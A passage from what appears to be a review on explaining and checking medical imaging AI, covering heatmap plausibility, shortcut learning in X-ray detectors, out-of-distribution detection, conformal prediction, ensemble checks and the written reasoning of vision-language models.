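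The brain tumour is the hardest case for a plausibility check. A heatmap shows which parts of the image influenced the network's output, but not how the network interpreted them. Software has to use the tumour to grade it properly, so a heatmap that highlights the tumour fits either grade. Similarly, a heatmap over a breast mass looks equally sensible whether the software has correctly identified a cancer or wrongly classified a harmless lump as one. An explanation that names features could expose that error, for example by listing a ragged border when the radiologist can see a smooth one.

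*Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2022) measured how often this problem arises, again with 16 heatmap methods and networks that grade brain tumours. It scored plausibility as the share of a heatmap's colour that fell inside the tumour outline, weighted by how much each type of scan mattered to the network. For Guided Grad-CAM, a sharper variant of Grad-CAM, the median score was 0.82 when the network's grade was right and 0.80 when it was wrong. For SmoothGrad, the median was 0.39 in both cases.

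The occlusion method, which covers one part of the scan at a time and records how the output changes, did best. Its median score was 0.55 for right grades and 0.24 for wrong ones, but the two groups overlapped so much that many scores could have come from either. Each map also took almost half an hour to compute. The advantage of several methods was partly due to tumour grade, because heatmaps of high-grade tumours generally scored higher. When the researchers analysed the two predicted grades separately, only occlusion and one similar method still distinguished right from wrong, and only for high-grade predictions. The comparison is rough because the test set had just 74 cases and the networks made few errors.

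On a second task, finding torn cartilage in knee MRI, none of the 12 methods tested produced significantly more plausible heatmaps for correct answers than for wrong ones. These heatmaps did no better than random ones in a deletion test, so they were unlikely to show where the network went wrong.

Jin and colleagues found that the plausibility of heatmaps for the brain scans tended to rise with the network's predicted probability, with correlations of up to 0.60. But a doctor can read that probability directly, so if a plausible heatmap mostly accompanies a high probability, a doctor who counts both as evidence is counting much of the same evidence twice.

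### Shortcuts that heatmaps did and did not expose

Implausible explanations should be most useful when a model relies on a shortcut, because the heatmap may mark something with no medical meaning. Heatmaps have revealed shortcuts this way in some well-known cases, though usually only in part.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained pneumonia detectors on X-rays from two American institutions. At Mount Sinai in New York, 34% of the X-rays were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Ranking the X-rays by institution, without looking at the lungs, gave an AUC of 0.86. A network trained on both sets reached an AUC of 0.93 on new X-rays from both institutions combined, but only 0.81 on those from Mount Sinai alone and 0.73 on those from the NIH alone.

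The researchers trained another network solely to identify which institution an X-ray came from. It recognised 22,050 of 22,062 NIH X-rays. Its heatmaps often highlighted a metal marker that radiographers place in the corner of the image to show left and right. No radiologist would accept that marker as a sign of pneumonia, so a plausibility check would flag a real problem here.

The marker was only one of the clues, however. The researchers divided each image into 49 regions, and on average 36 of them were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty. Removing the marker would therefore have left most of the shortcut in place. If a pneumonia detector used the same clues, its heatmap could cover the lungs and look reasonable.

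The researchers found another clue without using a heatmap. They trained a separate network to recognise departments within Mount Sinai, and it distinguished inpatient X-rays from emergency department X-rays with no errors. When the researchers looked through the images themselves, they found that the departments used machines from different manufacturers and that one set of images was stored with black and white reversed.

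The heatmaps came from the network that recognised institutions, so they don't prove that the pneumonia detectors used the marker. Zech and colleagues got better evidence by varying how common pneumonia was in each institution's training data. When it was equally common at both institutions, the detector did about as well on X-rays from a third source, in Indiana, as on its own test set (AUC 0.73 and 0.74). When nearly all the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, the AUC rose to 0.90 on the detector's own test set and fell to 0.64 in Indiana.

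Explanations were more useful for COVID-19. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt detectors like those many groups were publishing early in the pandemic. The positive training X-rays came mostly from figures in scientific papers and other online sources, and the negative ones came from a single American hospital. The detectors did well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

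Saliency maps suggested why. Some highlighted the lungs, but many highlighted the labels for left and right, arrows someone had added, the image edges or the shoulders. The researchers then trained a generator to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. It changed the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added or removed left and right labels. When the researchers swapped these labels between a positive and a negative X-ray, the predicted odds of COVID-19 moved with the label. Swapping random patches of the same size had a smaller effect.

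DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for clinical use. Their best argument is that a test at another hospital can miss a shortcut that works there too. For example, their networks could recognise a patient's sex in both sets of X-rays, so a detector could exploit a difference in infection rates between men and women in both places. But their explanations worked as leads for developers, who compared many images and confirmed their suspicions by experiment. Some of the maps marked the lungs, and a doctor who saw only one of those would have had no reason to doubt the detector.

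Some shortcuts are spread across the whole image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that test for specific differences between the positive and negative images in a dataset. They detected differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, but not in three collections that medical professionals had assembled. A blurred image is blurred over the lungs too, so a faithful heatmap for a COVID-19 detector that relied on sharpness might mark the same area a radiologist would choose.

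Restricting a network to the lungs may not remove dataset bias. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux used one network to outline the lungs and another to classify the image. The heatmaps matched areas that radiologists considered important, but the experiments still showed bias from the dataset.

*The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research* (Hill, Koback and Schilling, 2024) describes networks trained on more than 25,000 knee X-rays to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The AUC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. Knee anatomy doesn't show what people eat or drink, so the networks probably relied on clues about the patients and where their X-rays were taken. A heatmap over the knee joint would not have revealed this. The result looks suspicious only because the question is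 absurd. If the same network had predicted future knee pain, readers could have mistaken the same heatmap for evidence of a real discovery.

### Signals that people cannot see

Networks can also use real information that no expert can find in the image. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. Radiologists cannot normally see race on an X-ray, but the networks' AUC on X-rays was 0.91 to 0.99, including in tests at outside hospitals. Obvious proxies did not explain the result; body mass index alone, for example, gave an AUC of 0.55. The networks could predict race from images of different parts of the body, and they still could after the researchers filtered out much of the images' detail.

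If a disease is more common in one racial group in the training data, a detector that recognises race could raise the score for everyone in that group, although recognising race is not itself a diagnostic error. The heatmap might mark the lungs or the heart, and a radiologist could not tell that the detector had used that area to infer race.

Conversely, an explanation can look implausible when the prediction is good, as may happen when software predicts breast cancer from a normal-looking mammogram. For example, the software may give a woman a high five-year risk, with a heatmap marking an area where the radiologist sees only ordinary tissue. The network may have detected an early change that people cannot see, it may have responded to the type of scanner, or the heatmap may be wrong. The radiologist could not tell these possibilities apart by looking, because radiologists have not learned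 to recognize anything they could compare with the marked area.

Nearly every heatmap would look implausible, whether or not the woman later developed cancer, so the ratio from the earlier calculation would again be close to 1. Some radiologists might accept a heatmap that marked dense tissue, a known risk factor, but heatmaps would then look plausible for many women with dense breasts, most of whom will not develop cancer in the next five years.

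In *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, Wang and Wang (2022) tested a network with random weights, which classified only 0.1% of a set of ordinary photographs correctly. After they altered the photographs in ways too small for people to see, the untrained network classified 99.96% correctly. Its Grad-CAM maps looked much less sensible than those of a properly trained network, which classified 72% of the unaltered photographs correctly. The experiment shows that accuracy can come from a signal that people can't recognise in the explanation. It is an extreme example, though, and no guide to how medical networks behave, because Wang and Wang deliberately altered each photograph to steer the network towards the right answer.

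Such explanations can still be useful in research. If heatmaps marked the same kind of ordinary-looking tissue in many women who later developed cancer, researchers could look for an early sign of disease in that tissue. Any sign they found would need support from the women's outcomes, because a radiologist's opinion of the heatmaps could not confirm it.

### Is plausibility a mark of a good explanation?

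Many developers use plausibility to judge their explanation methods. Of the papers that Nauta and colleagues reviewed, 181 evaluated their explanation method quantitatively, and 68 of those measured plausibility. No other quality was measured more often.

In their 2022 guidelines, Jin and colleagues gave plausibility a narrower role by asking for *informative plausibility*, which means that explanations should look plausible when the output is right and implausible when it is wrong. The explanation method first had to be faithful to the model. Otherwise, doctors might reject good advice because of a poor heatmap or accept bad advice because of an attractive one.

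A year later, *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2023) argued against using plausibility to judge or improve explainable AI (XAI) methods at all. This was only a partial reversal, because the 2022 guidelines had already said that developers should not choose a method for its plausibility score. The later paper explains more fully why choosing a method that way would do harm.

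Changing the explanation method does not change the network's errors, so a method that makes explanations more plausible in general will also make them more plausible for wrong outputs, unless something ties plausibility to correctness. Jin and colleagues call a plausible explanation of a wrong output a *misleading explanation*. Across the 16 methods tested on the brain scans, those with the most plausible heatmaps on average also tended to produce the most misleading explanations. The methods also differed in faithfulness, and the sample was too small to separate the effect of faithfulness from that of plausibility.

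They also consider a doctor who either accepts the software's answer or ignores it, and is more likely to accept it if the explanation is plausible. They prove that if plausibility is unrelated to whether the answer is right, the pair can never be more accurate than the better of the two alone, because their joint accuracy is an average of their separate accuracies. For example, if the doctor is right in 80% of cases and the software in 90%, and the doctor accepts half of its answers, together they are right in 85%.

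A weak link between plausibility and correctness may not be enough either. Suppose instead that the doctor is right in 90% of cases and the software in 80%, that their errors are unrelated, and that the doctor accepts every answer with a plausible explanation. If 90% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones look plausible:

1. The doctor accepts a right answer in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of cases.
2. The doctor rejects the software's answer in 14% of cases (8% where it was right and 6% where it was wrong), and is right in nine tenths of those, or about 13% of all cases.
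3. Together they are right in about 85% of cases, which is worse than the doctor alone.

If only 20% of wrong answers look plausible, the total rises to about 94%, which is better than either alone.

Unlike the doctors in the model, real doctors can weigh the software's answer against their own, or rely on it mainly for cases they find difficult. They might then do better than either they or the software would alone, even if the explanations are uninformative. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their model is the simplest one. A study with neurosurgeons gives some support to the model's assumption that plausible explanations make doctors more likely to agree with the software.

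Jacovi and Goldberg object to making plausibility a goal. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they argue that people ask for an explanation to understand a decision, not to be persuaded that it is right. They therefore see an ethical problem in developers rewarding a system for plausibility, because the system's goal then differs from its users'.

Wang and Wang call plausibility a pitfall and show that it can have little to do with correctness. They took a simple model that recognises handwritten digits and increased the weight of the top left pixel equally for all ten digits. Every digit's score rose by the same amount, so the model's answers didn't change and accuracy stayed at 79.5%. But the most important pixel was now always the one in the empty corner, so the share of explanations in which it fell within the area around the digit dropped from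 100% to 0%.

Those who defend plausibility do so for a different purpose, which is to help people understand explanations. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) argues that people cannot make sense of an implausible explanation, and cannot use one they don't understand. Dembinsky and colleagues include plausibility among the qualities an explanation should have because it helps people accept and interpret it.

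Understanding does not always require plausibility. Jin and colleagues imagine a classifier that recognises a bee by the flower it is sitting on. A heatmap highlighting the flower would be puzzling, but a caption naming the flower would make the mistake easy to understand. Similarly, "the score came mainly from the chest drain" would be a clear but implausible explanation of a pneumothorax alert. Dembinsky and colleagues also count a method's giving different explanations for different images as plausible behaviour. That is a reasonable demand, but it does not require the explanations to agree with a radiologist.

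Some of the disagreement goes away once changes to the network are distinguished from changes to its heatmaps. If developers train the network to rely on the lungs instead of the labels, its explanations may become more plausible because the network has improved. Adjusting only the heatmaps can also make the explanations more plausible, but the network still makes as many errors as before. A higher plausibility score is therefore little evidence that the network has improved unless the developer says which one changed.

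The score also depends on who is judging. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper about language models, argues that studies often ignore the judges' expertise and the possibility that several explanations are valid. The same problem arises in medical imaging. Two radiologists may reach the same diagnosis from different signs, and the neurosurgeons who rated the brain tumour heatmaps hardly agreed with one another.

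Plausibility can still help to find suspect cases, the use that Jin and colleagues still support. In the first example, 20% of all alerts were wrong, but 43% of those with implausible explanations were. If a department had time to recheck 140 of the 1,000 alerts, choosing the ones with implausible explanations would find 60 errors, while choosing at random would find about 28. This would be worthwhile even though most of the rechecked alerts would be correct.

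How well it works depends on the explanation method, and results so far are modest. Jin and colleagues report correlations of about 0.3 to 0.4 between plausibility and the quality of the network's decisions on the brain tumour task. They also cite a study of chest X-rays in which only two of six methods were good at revealing a planted false clue to an enlarged heart. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) notes that an unreasonable explanation may also result from a fault in the explanation method rather than the model. Rejecting alerts just because their heatmaps look odd would therefore discard some correct ones.

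Jin and colleagues suggest telling users how often plausible explanations accompany wrong outputs, just as users would want to know the software's error rate. They also suggest showing the second most likely answer with its own explanation. If the heatmaps for "pneumothorax" and "no pneumothorax" both mark the same line at the edge of the lung, the radiologist can see that the location alone does not favour either answer and look more closely at whether the line is the edge of a collapsed lung or a skin fold.

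## Which errors can automatic checks catch?

Radiologists have to judge heatmaps by eye, one case at a time, whereas software can check every case. Most software checks don't use the model's explanation. They test the image before the model processes it, then the output, and then how much to rely on that output.

### Is it the right kind of image?

The simplest input checks read the image file's header, which records details such as the body part, view, scanner settings and patient's age. These details are enough to reject a side view or a child's X-ray if the software accepts neither. Headers are sometimes wrong or incomplete, so developers may check the image itself too. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) gives an example from eye clinics, where software built for photographs of the retina may receive a picture of the outside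 of the eye or a chest X-ray.

An image of the right kind may still be too poor to use. In *Quality-aware Cine Cardiac MRI Reconstruction and Analysis from Undersampled k-space Data* (2021), a network classifies heart MRI scans as analysable or non-analysable before other software outlines the heart.

It is harder to detect an image that looks normal to a person but differs from the training data, perhaps because it comes from a new scanner. Researchers call this *out-of-distribution detection*. One common method uses the Mahalanobis distance:

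1. Pass the training images through a network that turns each one into a list of numbers, called features.
2. Calculate the average of each feature (together, μ) and how the features vary with one another (the covariance, Σ).
3. Turn the new image into the same kind of list, e.
4. Calculate its distance from the average: s = (e − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e − μ).
5. Flag the image if s is above a threshold, such as the value that only 1% of familiar images exceed.

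The covariance makes s larger for unusual combinations of features. Suppose the features are lung height and width, with a correlation of 0.8. If both are two standard deviations above average, the patient is probably large, and s is 4.4. If the height is two standard deviations above average and the width two below, s is 40, although each measurement is just as far from average as before.

Software can be accurate even on scans that are very different from its training data. Joham, Guglielmo and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection*, trained software to outline the prostate on MRI scans from one hospital and tested it on scans from five other sites. They measured accuracy with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap of two outlines divided by the sum of their sizes. Two outlines of 100 pixels each that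 share 80 pixels have a Dice of 0.8. The average Dice was 0.93 at the original hospital. Three of the other sites used a receiver coil inside the rectum instead of on the body surface, so their scans differed from the training scans in the same obvious way. The average Dice was 0.18 at one, 0.63 at another and 0.89 at the third. A check that rejected every scan made with the internal coil would have prevented many bad outlines at the first two sites but discarded mostly good ones at the third.

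A small distance also does not mean that the output is right. Joham and colleagues tested whether distances could pick out the worst outlines within each site. At every possible cut-off, they compared the error remaining among the outlines a method ranked as safest with the error that would remain under a perfect ranking, then averaged the difference. This excess error was 0.073 on the Dice scale with features of the whole image, and 0.030 when they drew the outline on the scan and used only features from the outlined region. The whole-image features mostly captured how a site's scans looked. A method that uses such features can still do well in a test that pools all the sites, because it only has to rank outlines from difficult sites as riskier than those from easy ones.

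Developers also can't know in advance how the next unfamiliar image will differ. *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation* (2025) describes separate detectors for expected problems, such as scans of patients with a blood clot in the lung. For this reason, it recommends averaging the detectors in routine use. None of these methods is likely to catch a shortcut that was common in training. For example, if many of the training X-rays showed chest drains, a check would probably not flag a new X-ray as unfamiliar for showing one.

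### Does the output make anatomical sense?

Software can check a model's outline against simple anatomical rules, for example, that a lung should be in one piece, lie inside the rib cage and have a plausible size. *Beyond Ground Truth* (2026) applies rules of this kind to dental images. Its quality score gives 40% of the weight to the network's confidence, 40% to the sharpness of the outline's edges and 20% to whether the outline is in one piece, with a penalty for an unrealistic area. An outline of the wrong tooth would probably still score well if its edges were sharp and the network was confident.

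Developers can learn rules from correct outlines instead of writing them by hand. Joham and colleagues calculated the Mahalanobis distance for measurements of an outline's shape, such as its roundness, flatness and greatest diameter. The distance ranked the prostate outlines about as well as the best image features, with an excess error of 0.028. But it can miss an outline that has a normal prostate shape and is in the wrong place.

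*Reverse classification accuracy* uses the image as well as the outline. *Reverse Classification Accuracy* (2017) introduced the idea, which is to treat the new outline as if it were correct and see whether it helps to outline other scans whose correct outlines are known. If it works on none of them, it is probably poor. Robinson, Valindria and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Quality Control in Image Segmentation*, reversed the direction for heart MRI:

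1. Take 100 reference scans with outlines that experts have verified.
2. Stretch and bend each reference scan until it matches the new scan as closely as possible.
3. Apply the same distortion to its expert outline.
4. Calculate the Dice between each distorted expert outline and the software's outline.
5. Use the highest of the 100 values as the estimate of the software's Dice.

They tested the check on outlines from software they had deliberately made unreliable, using 4,805 scans that people had also outlined. When they defined a poor outline as one with a Dice score below 0.7, the check caught 443 of 589 poor outlines (75%) and wrongly flagged 77 of 4,216 good ones (1.8%). When they instead defined it as one whose surface was on average more than 2 mm from the correct one, the check caught 97% of poor outlines. The share of errors a check catches therefore depends on how its developers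 define an error.

The right limit also depends on the structure being outlined. For the heart as a whole, the check correctly passed 898 of 900 outlines from a much better network. For the muscle of the left ventricle alone, it underestimated the Dice so much that it classified only about 5% of the outlines correctly. The muscle is a thin ring, so a small misalignment removes much of the overlap. With the 2 mm limit, the check classified all the muscle outlines correctly.

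The check took about 11 minutes per scan, too long for staff to learn that a scan needs repeating while the patient is still in the machine. *ConfIC-RCA* (Cosarinsky, Billot and colleagues, 2025) replaced the stretching with general-purpose networks that can perform an outlining task from one example. This version took less than a second per image, compared with about a minute for the older method on the same computer, and was about as accurate on most of ten datasets.

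A simpler alternative is to train a network to predict the Dice score directly. *Automatic quality control framework for more reliable integration* (2021) reports an average error of about 0.05 for the best version, which tended to overestimate quality. Another version had a larger average error but found more of the failed outlines because it slightly underestimated quality, which is preferable in a safety check.

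### A heart scan that passes the rules

Heart MRI allows stricter rules because the measurements have to be consistent with each other. Suppose the left ventricle, the chamber that pumps blood to the body, holds 120 mL when full and 50 mL after it contracts. Its *stroke volume*, the amount of blood it pumps out with each beat, is 70 mL. Its *ejection fraction*, the share it pumps out, is 70/120, or 58%, which is normal.

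The right ventricle pumps the same blood through the lungs, so its stroke volume should be about the same. If the software reports 35 mL for the right ventricle, at least one outline is probably wrong. The rule does not apply to patients with a leaking valve or a shunt, an abnormal connection that lets blood bypass part of the circulation. In those patients a mismatch may be a real sign of disease.

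The table shows what happens when the outlines are wrong in two other ways.

| | Correct outlines | Every outline 20% too large | Only the contracted left ventricle 20% too large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left ventricle, full | 120 mL | 144 mL | 120 mL |
| Left ventricle, contracted | 50 mL | 60 mL | 60 mL |
| Left stroke volume | 70 mL | 84 mL | 60 mL |
| Right stroke volume | 70 mL | 84 mL | 70 mL |
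| Ejection fraction | 58% | 58% | 50% |

If every outline is 20% too large, the ejection fraction doesn't change and the two stroke volumes still match, so the outlines pass both rules. But a 120 mL ventricle is measured as 144 mL, which could make a healthy heart look enlarged. An estimate of the Dice may not catch this error either, because an outline that contains the whole ventricle plus 20% has a Dice of 2 × 120 / (120 + 144), or 0.91, far above the limit of 0.7.

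In the last column, the ejection fraction has dropped to 50%, which might change the patient's diagnosis. But the stroke volumes differ by only 10 mL, and a rule strict enough to flag that difference would also flag many scans with ordinary measurement error.

Some rules can never fail because of how the software calculates its results. The heart MRI pipeline described above measures the ventricle throughout the heartbeat and takes the largest volume as full and the smallest as contracted, so checking that the full volume is larger than the contracted one would catch no errors. Worse, if the software draws one outline far too large, that outline supplies the "full" volume.

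### What a probability or a guarantee covers

Many outputs have no shape to check. A pneumothorax detector, for example, may return only a score, so the remaining checks test how reliable that score is. A score is *calibrated* if it matches how often the finding is present. The scores of the Munich detectors described earlier were not calibrated.

Calibration is measured across a group of patients. If 2% of a clinic's patients have a pneumothorax, software that gives every patient a score of 0.02 is perfectly calibrated but useless for identifying them. *CARD* (2026), a paper on outlining MRI scans, distinguishes calibration from uncertainty estimates that measure how much several predictions for the same image vary. Those predictions may come from separately trained networks or from one network with parts switched off at random. If all the predictions are wrong in the same way, the estimated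 uncertainty is low.

*Conformal prediction* offers something closer to a guarantee. The software gives a set of possible answers instead of one, and developers use patients with known diagnoses to decide how large the set has to be. A simple version for skin photographs, with an accepted error rate of 10%, works like this:

1. Run the model on 99 photographs that it was not trained on.
2. Give each photograph a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct diagnosis. High scores mean the model did badly.
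3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold.
4. For a new patient, list every diagnosis whose score would be at or below the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.7, the list includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.3. If the model gives a patient a probability of 0.55 for a mole and 0.35 for melanoma, the list includes both.

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) proves the general rule, which sets the threshold at the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of calibration cases and α is the error rate. Here that is 100 × 0.9 = 90. The rule works because, if the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. In 90 of them it is no higher than the threshold, so the list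 contains the correct diagnosis with a probability of 90%. At this error rate, with eight or fewer calibration cases, the position is higher than the number of scores, so the list has to include every diagnosis.

The 90% guarantee holds however bad the model is, but it is an average over similar patients and possible calibration sets, so it does not mean that a particular patient's list has a 90% chance of including the correct diagnosis. According to *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019), no method can guarantee 90% for each kind of patient without making assumptions about the data. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) reports that, on photographs of seven skin conditions, the lists met the overall target but included the correct diagnosis too rarely for melanoma and more often than necessary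 for harmless moles.

The guarantee is also weak when there are only two answers. Mehrtens and colleagues point out that software could meet a 90% target by answering "both" for 90% of patients and giving a single, wrong answer for the other 10%, so every definite answer would be wrong.

Hospitals usually calibrate software once and then use it for many patients, so its performance depends on which images were drawn for calibration. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, calibrated a classifier of colon tissue many times with a target coverage of 90%. With 10 images per calibration set, 19% of the sets gave less than 85% coverage. With 200 images, the problem disappeared.

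A larger calibration set does not help if the patients or the scanner change. Cosarinsky and colleagues used conformal prediction to put a range around each estimated Dice. The ranges should have contained the true value 90% of the time, but they did so 82% to 96% of the time, depending on the dataset and the version of the method. They think differences between the calibration and test images caused this, because coverage reached 90% when both came from the same source. Coverage fell much further, to between 22% and 25%, when *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested kidney disease models, which do not use images, on a new group of patients. Some of these models still gave nearly every patient a single answer.

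Recalibrating on new patients can restore the guarantee. Mehrtens and colleagues recalibrated with 1,000 tissue images from new hospitals. But someone has to notice the change first, and measuring coverage requires the correct diagnoses. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* warns that a system may report its uncertainty but cannot determine whether those estimates are still reliable in a new setting.

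### Results on clinical images

Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, tested a check that a hospital could add to a commercial product without access to its inner workings. They trained five networks to detect bleeding in the brain and compared the networks' answers with those of an FDA-cleared detector on 2,919 CT scans.

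| | Detector right | Detector wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five networks agree with it | 1,479 | 138 | 1,617 |
| At least one disagrees | 848 | 454 | 1,302 |
| Total | 2,327 | 592 | 2,919 |

Flagging every disagreement would have caught 77% of the errors, but would also have flagged 36% of the correct outputs. When all five networks agreed, the detector was still wrong in 8.5% of cases, compared with 20% overall. The study's totals imply that 117 of the 138 undetected errors were missed haemorrhages. Most of the 138 scans showed a very faint haemorrhage or something that looked like one, such as a calcification or a tumour.

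A check that flags 45% of all scans would save radiologists little work, so Fang and colleagues also tried stricter thresholds. They flagged a negative result only when all five networks disagreed with it. Their figures imply that if 5% of patients had a haemorrhage, the detector would miss about 20 haemorrhages per 1,000 scans. The check would catch about 4 of these and prompt about 14 unnecessary reviews. It worked better for positive results, a larger share of which were wrong. These calculations assume that radiologists always read flagged scans correctly, and the study did not measure how long the reviews would take.

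*AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), describes a test of the opposite policy, in which radiologists skip the cases that the software is sure about. The study used 41,469 Dutch breast screening examinations, and the software gave each one a cancer score and an uncertainty score. In the half of the data reserved for testing, the software rated 38% of examinations as certain. Its AUC was 0.96 on those and 0.87 on the rest. If the software had decided the certain cases alone and two radiologists had read the others, the cancer detection rate would have been 6.6 per 1,000 instead of 6.7.

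In that simulation, the software classified one cancer that screening had found as normal with high confidence. The 52-year-old woman had small calcifications that turned out to be an early cancer confined to the milk ducts. One of the two radiologists had also called her mammogram normal. With this strategy, radiologists would read 38% fewer examinations. Their reading time might fall by less because the remaining cases may be harder, but the researchers did not test this.

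*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports reading times for a related use of AI, as a check on human readers. The software flagged 1,345 examinations (12.4%) for an extra reading. About 90% of these readings took no longer than a routine one, which averages 59 seconds. At 59 seconds each, the extra readings would take about 22 hours, or 7 seconds for every woman screened. They led to 55 recalls and found 11 cancers. A stricter threshold would have flagged 896 examinations and still found 10 of the 11. Extra readings may take much longer for CT or MRI, where one examination can contain hundreds of images.

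### Errors that pass every check

Adding checks helps most when they miss different errors. If three checks each caught 75% of errors independently, fewer than 2% would get past all three. In practice, several checks tend to fail on the same cases. The five networks in the haemorrhage study had different designs but were all trained on the same public collection of scans. The maker of the commercial detector has not disclosed its training data, so the detector may have been trained on that collection too.

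Mistakes in the reference diagnoses can make checks fail in the same way. If the radiologists who labelled the images overlooked faint pneumothoraces, a network can learn to overlook them too. Calibration and conformal prediction would then count its wrong answers as correct, because both measure agreement with the labels.

Automatic checks are therefore best at catching gross failures, such as the wrong body part, a fragmented outline or two ventricles that pump very different amounts, and worst at catching confident mistakes that look anatomically normal on a familiar kind of image. Suppose the software misses a faint pneumothorax on an ordinary frontal X-ray of an adult. The header is correct and the image is close to the training average. The software draws no box, so there is no shape to test. It gives a score of 0.02, which may be well calibrated. If so, about 20 of every 1,000 patients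 with that score have a pneumothorax, and this patient is one of them. Other networks trained on similar X-rays also score the lungs as normal. No check flags the error, and the patient's best chance of a diagnosis is a radiologist who reads the whole image anyway or a doctor who orders a CT scan because the chest pain remains unexplained.

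## Can a language model's written reasoning about an image be checked?

The automatic checks described so far test images, outlines and scores. Some newer systems produce text instead, such as a diagnosis with reasons or a draft of the radiologist's whole report. Such products are already on the market. The drafting tool a2z-Drafter has EU certification and covers 182 findings on CT scans, according to its maker, a2z Radiology AI. The radiologist reviews the complete scan independently and remains responsible for the diagnosis.

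A language model can describe an image convincingly without relying on it, so its written reasons can be harder to judge than they look. They seem easier to judge than a heatmap because a radiologist can disagree with a sentence.

### How the text is produced

A *vision-language model* takes images and text as input and produces text. For a chest X-ray, it works roughly like this:

1. An image encoder divides the X-ray into patches and turns each one into a list of numbers.
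2. A connecting layer converts these lists into the form that the language model uses for words.
3. The language model receives them together with the question, the patient's history and perhaps an earlier scan or report.
4. It calculates which word is likely to come next, adds one and repeats the calculation until the text is finished.

*Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes how one maker trained such a model. The language model first learned from radiology reports. The image encoder then learned to match about 6 million images with their own reports rather than similar but wrong ones. Finally, the combined model was trained to answer questions in written clinical conversations. Reports drafted by the previous version were rated "clinically acceptable" in 65.4% of evaluations, compared with 79.6% for radiologists' reports.

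Each new word depends on the image and all the text before it, and the finished report does not show how much the image and the text contributed. If the request mentions sudden chest pain in a tall young man, "pneumothorax" is already a likely word. A sentence about a thin line along the chest wall then becomes likely too, because the reports the model learned from often mention the two together.

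### What a radiologist can check

Suppose a draft report reads: "A thin line runs parallel to the left chest wall, with no lung markings beyond it, so there is a left pneumothorax." There are three things to check.

| Question | How to answer it | Possible at the workstation? |
|---|---|---|
| Is the line in the image? | Look at the X-ray | Yes, if the finding is visible |
| Does a pneumothorax follow from the line and the missing markings? | Apply medical knowledge to the text | Yes |
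| Did the line lead the model to its answer? | Change the image or the model's reasoning and run the model again | Not with ordinary reporting software |

In *CheXthought* (Sharma, Long and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists did the first two checks on written reasoning about 300 chest X-rays. They scored it from 1 to 5 without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. For factual accuracy, human reasoning averaged 4.88, GPT 5.2 averaged 4.19 and Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 3.83. The models scored even lower on location, with 3.79 for GPT 5.2 and 3.50 for Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 4.88 for humans, and both did worse when the X-ray was abnormal.

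The radiologists also scored whether the conclusions followed from the findings. Humans averaged 4.84 and the models between 3.99 and 4.37. The study calls this "causal support", but the score measures the logic of the text, so a perfect score would not show that the stated findings caused the model's answer.

### Right answers, flawed reasons

*Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 with vision on 207 multiple-choice questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) Image Challenge, a quiz for medical professionals. The model answered 81.6% correctly, compared with 77.8% for physicians without reference material and 95.2% for physicians who could look things up.

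Physicians then examined the model's reasons, with the official explanations available. They found flaws in the reasons for 35.5% of its correct answers (about 60 of 169). The most common mistakes were in describing the image (27.2%), followed by reasoning (12.4%) and medical knowledge (8.9%). In one case, the model correctly diagnosed syphilis but did not recognise that two skin lesions seen from different angles had the same cause.

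Only one physician judged each question in the main analysis. A second physician judged 34 of the image descriptions, and the two agreed only moderately. Physicians who answered more questions correctly themselves tended to find more flaws. This may mean that people are worst at checking a model's reasoning when they most need help, although there were only nine physicians, each covering a different specialty.

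### Removing or swapping the image

Researchers test whether an answer depends on an image by changing the image and running the model again. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) defines a model as visually reliant if its prediction changes when the image is missing or uninformative.

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) removed the images from a set of NEJM questions. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 81% to 68%, so the text was enough to answer many of them. On 175 questions that clinicians agreed required the image, GPT-5 scored 66% with the image and 38% without it, compared with 20% for guessing. GPT-4o scored just 3% without the images because it often declined to answer, which would be safer in a clinic.

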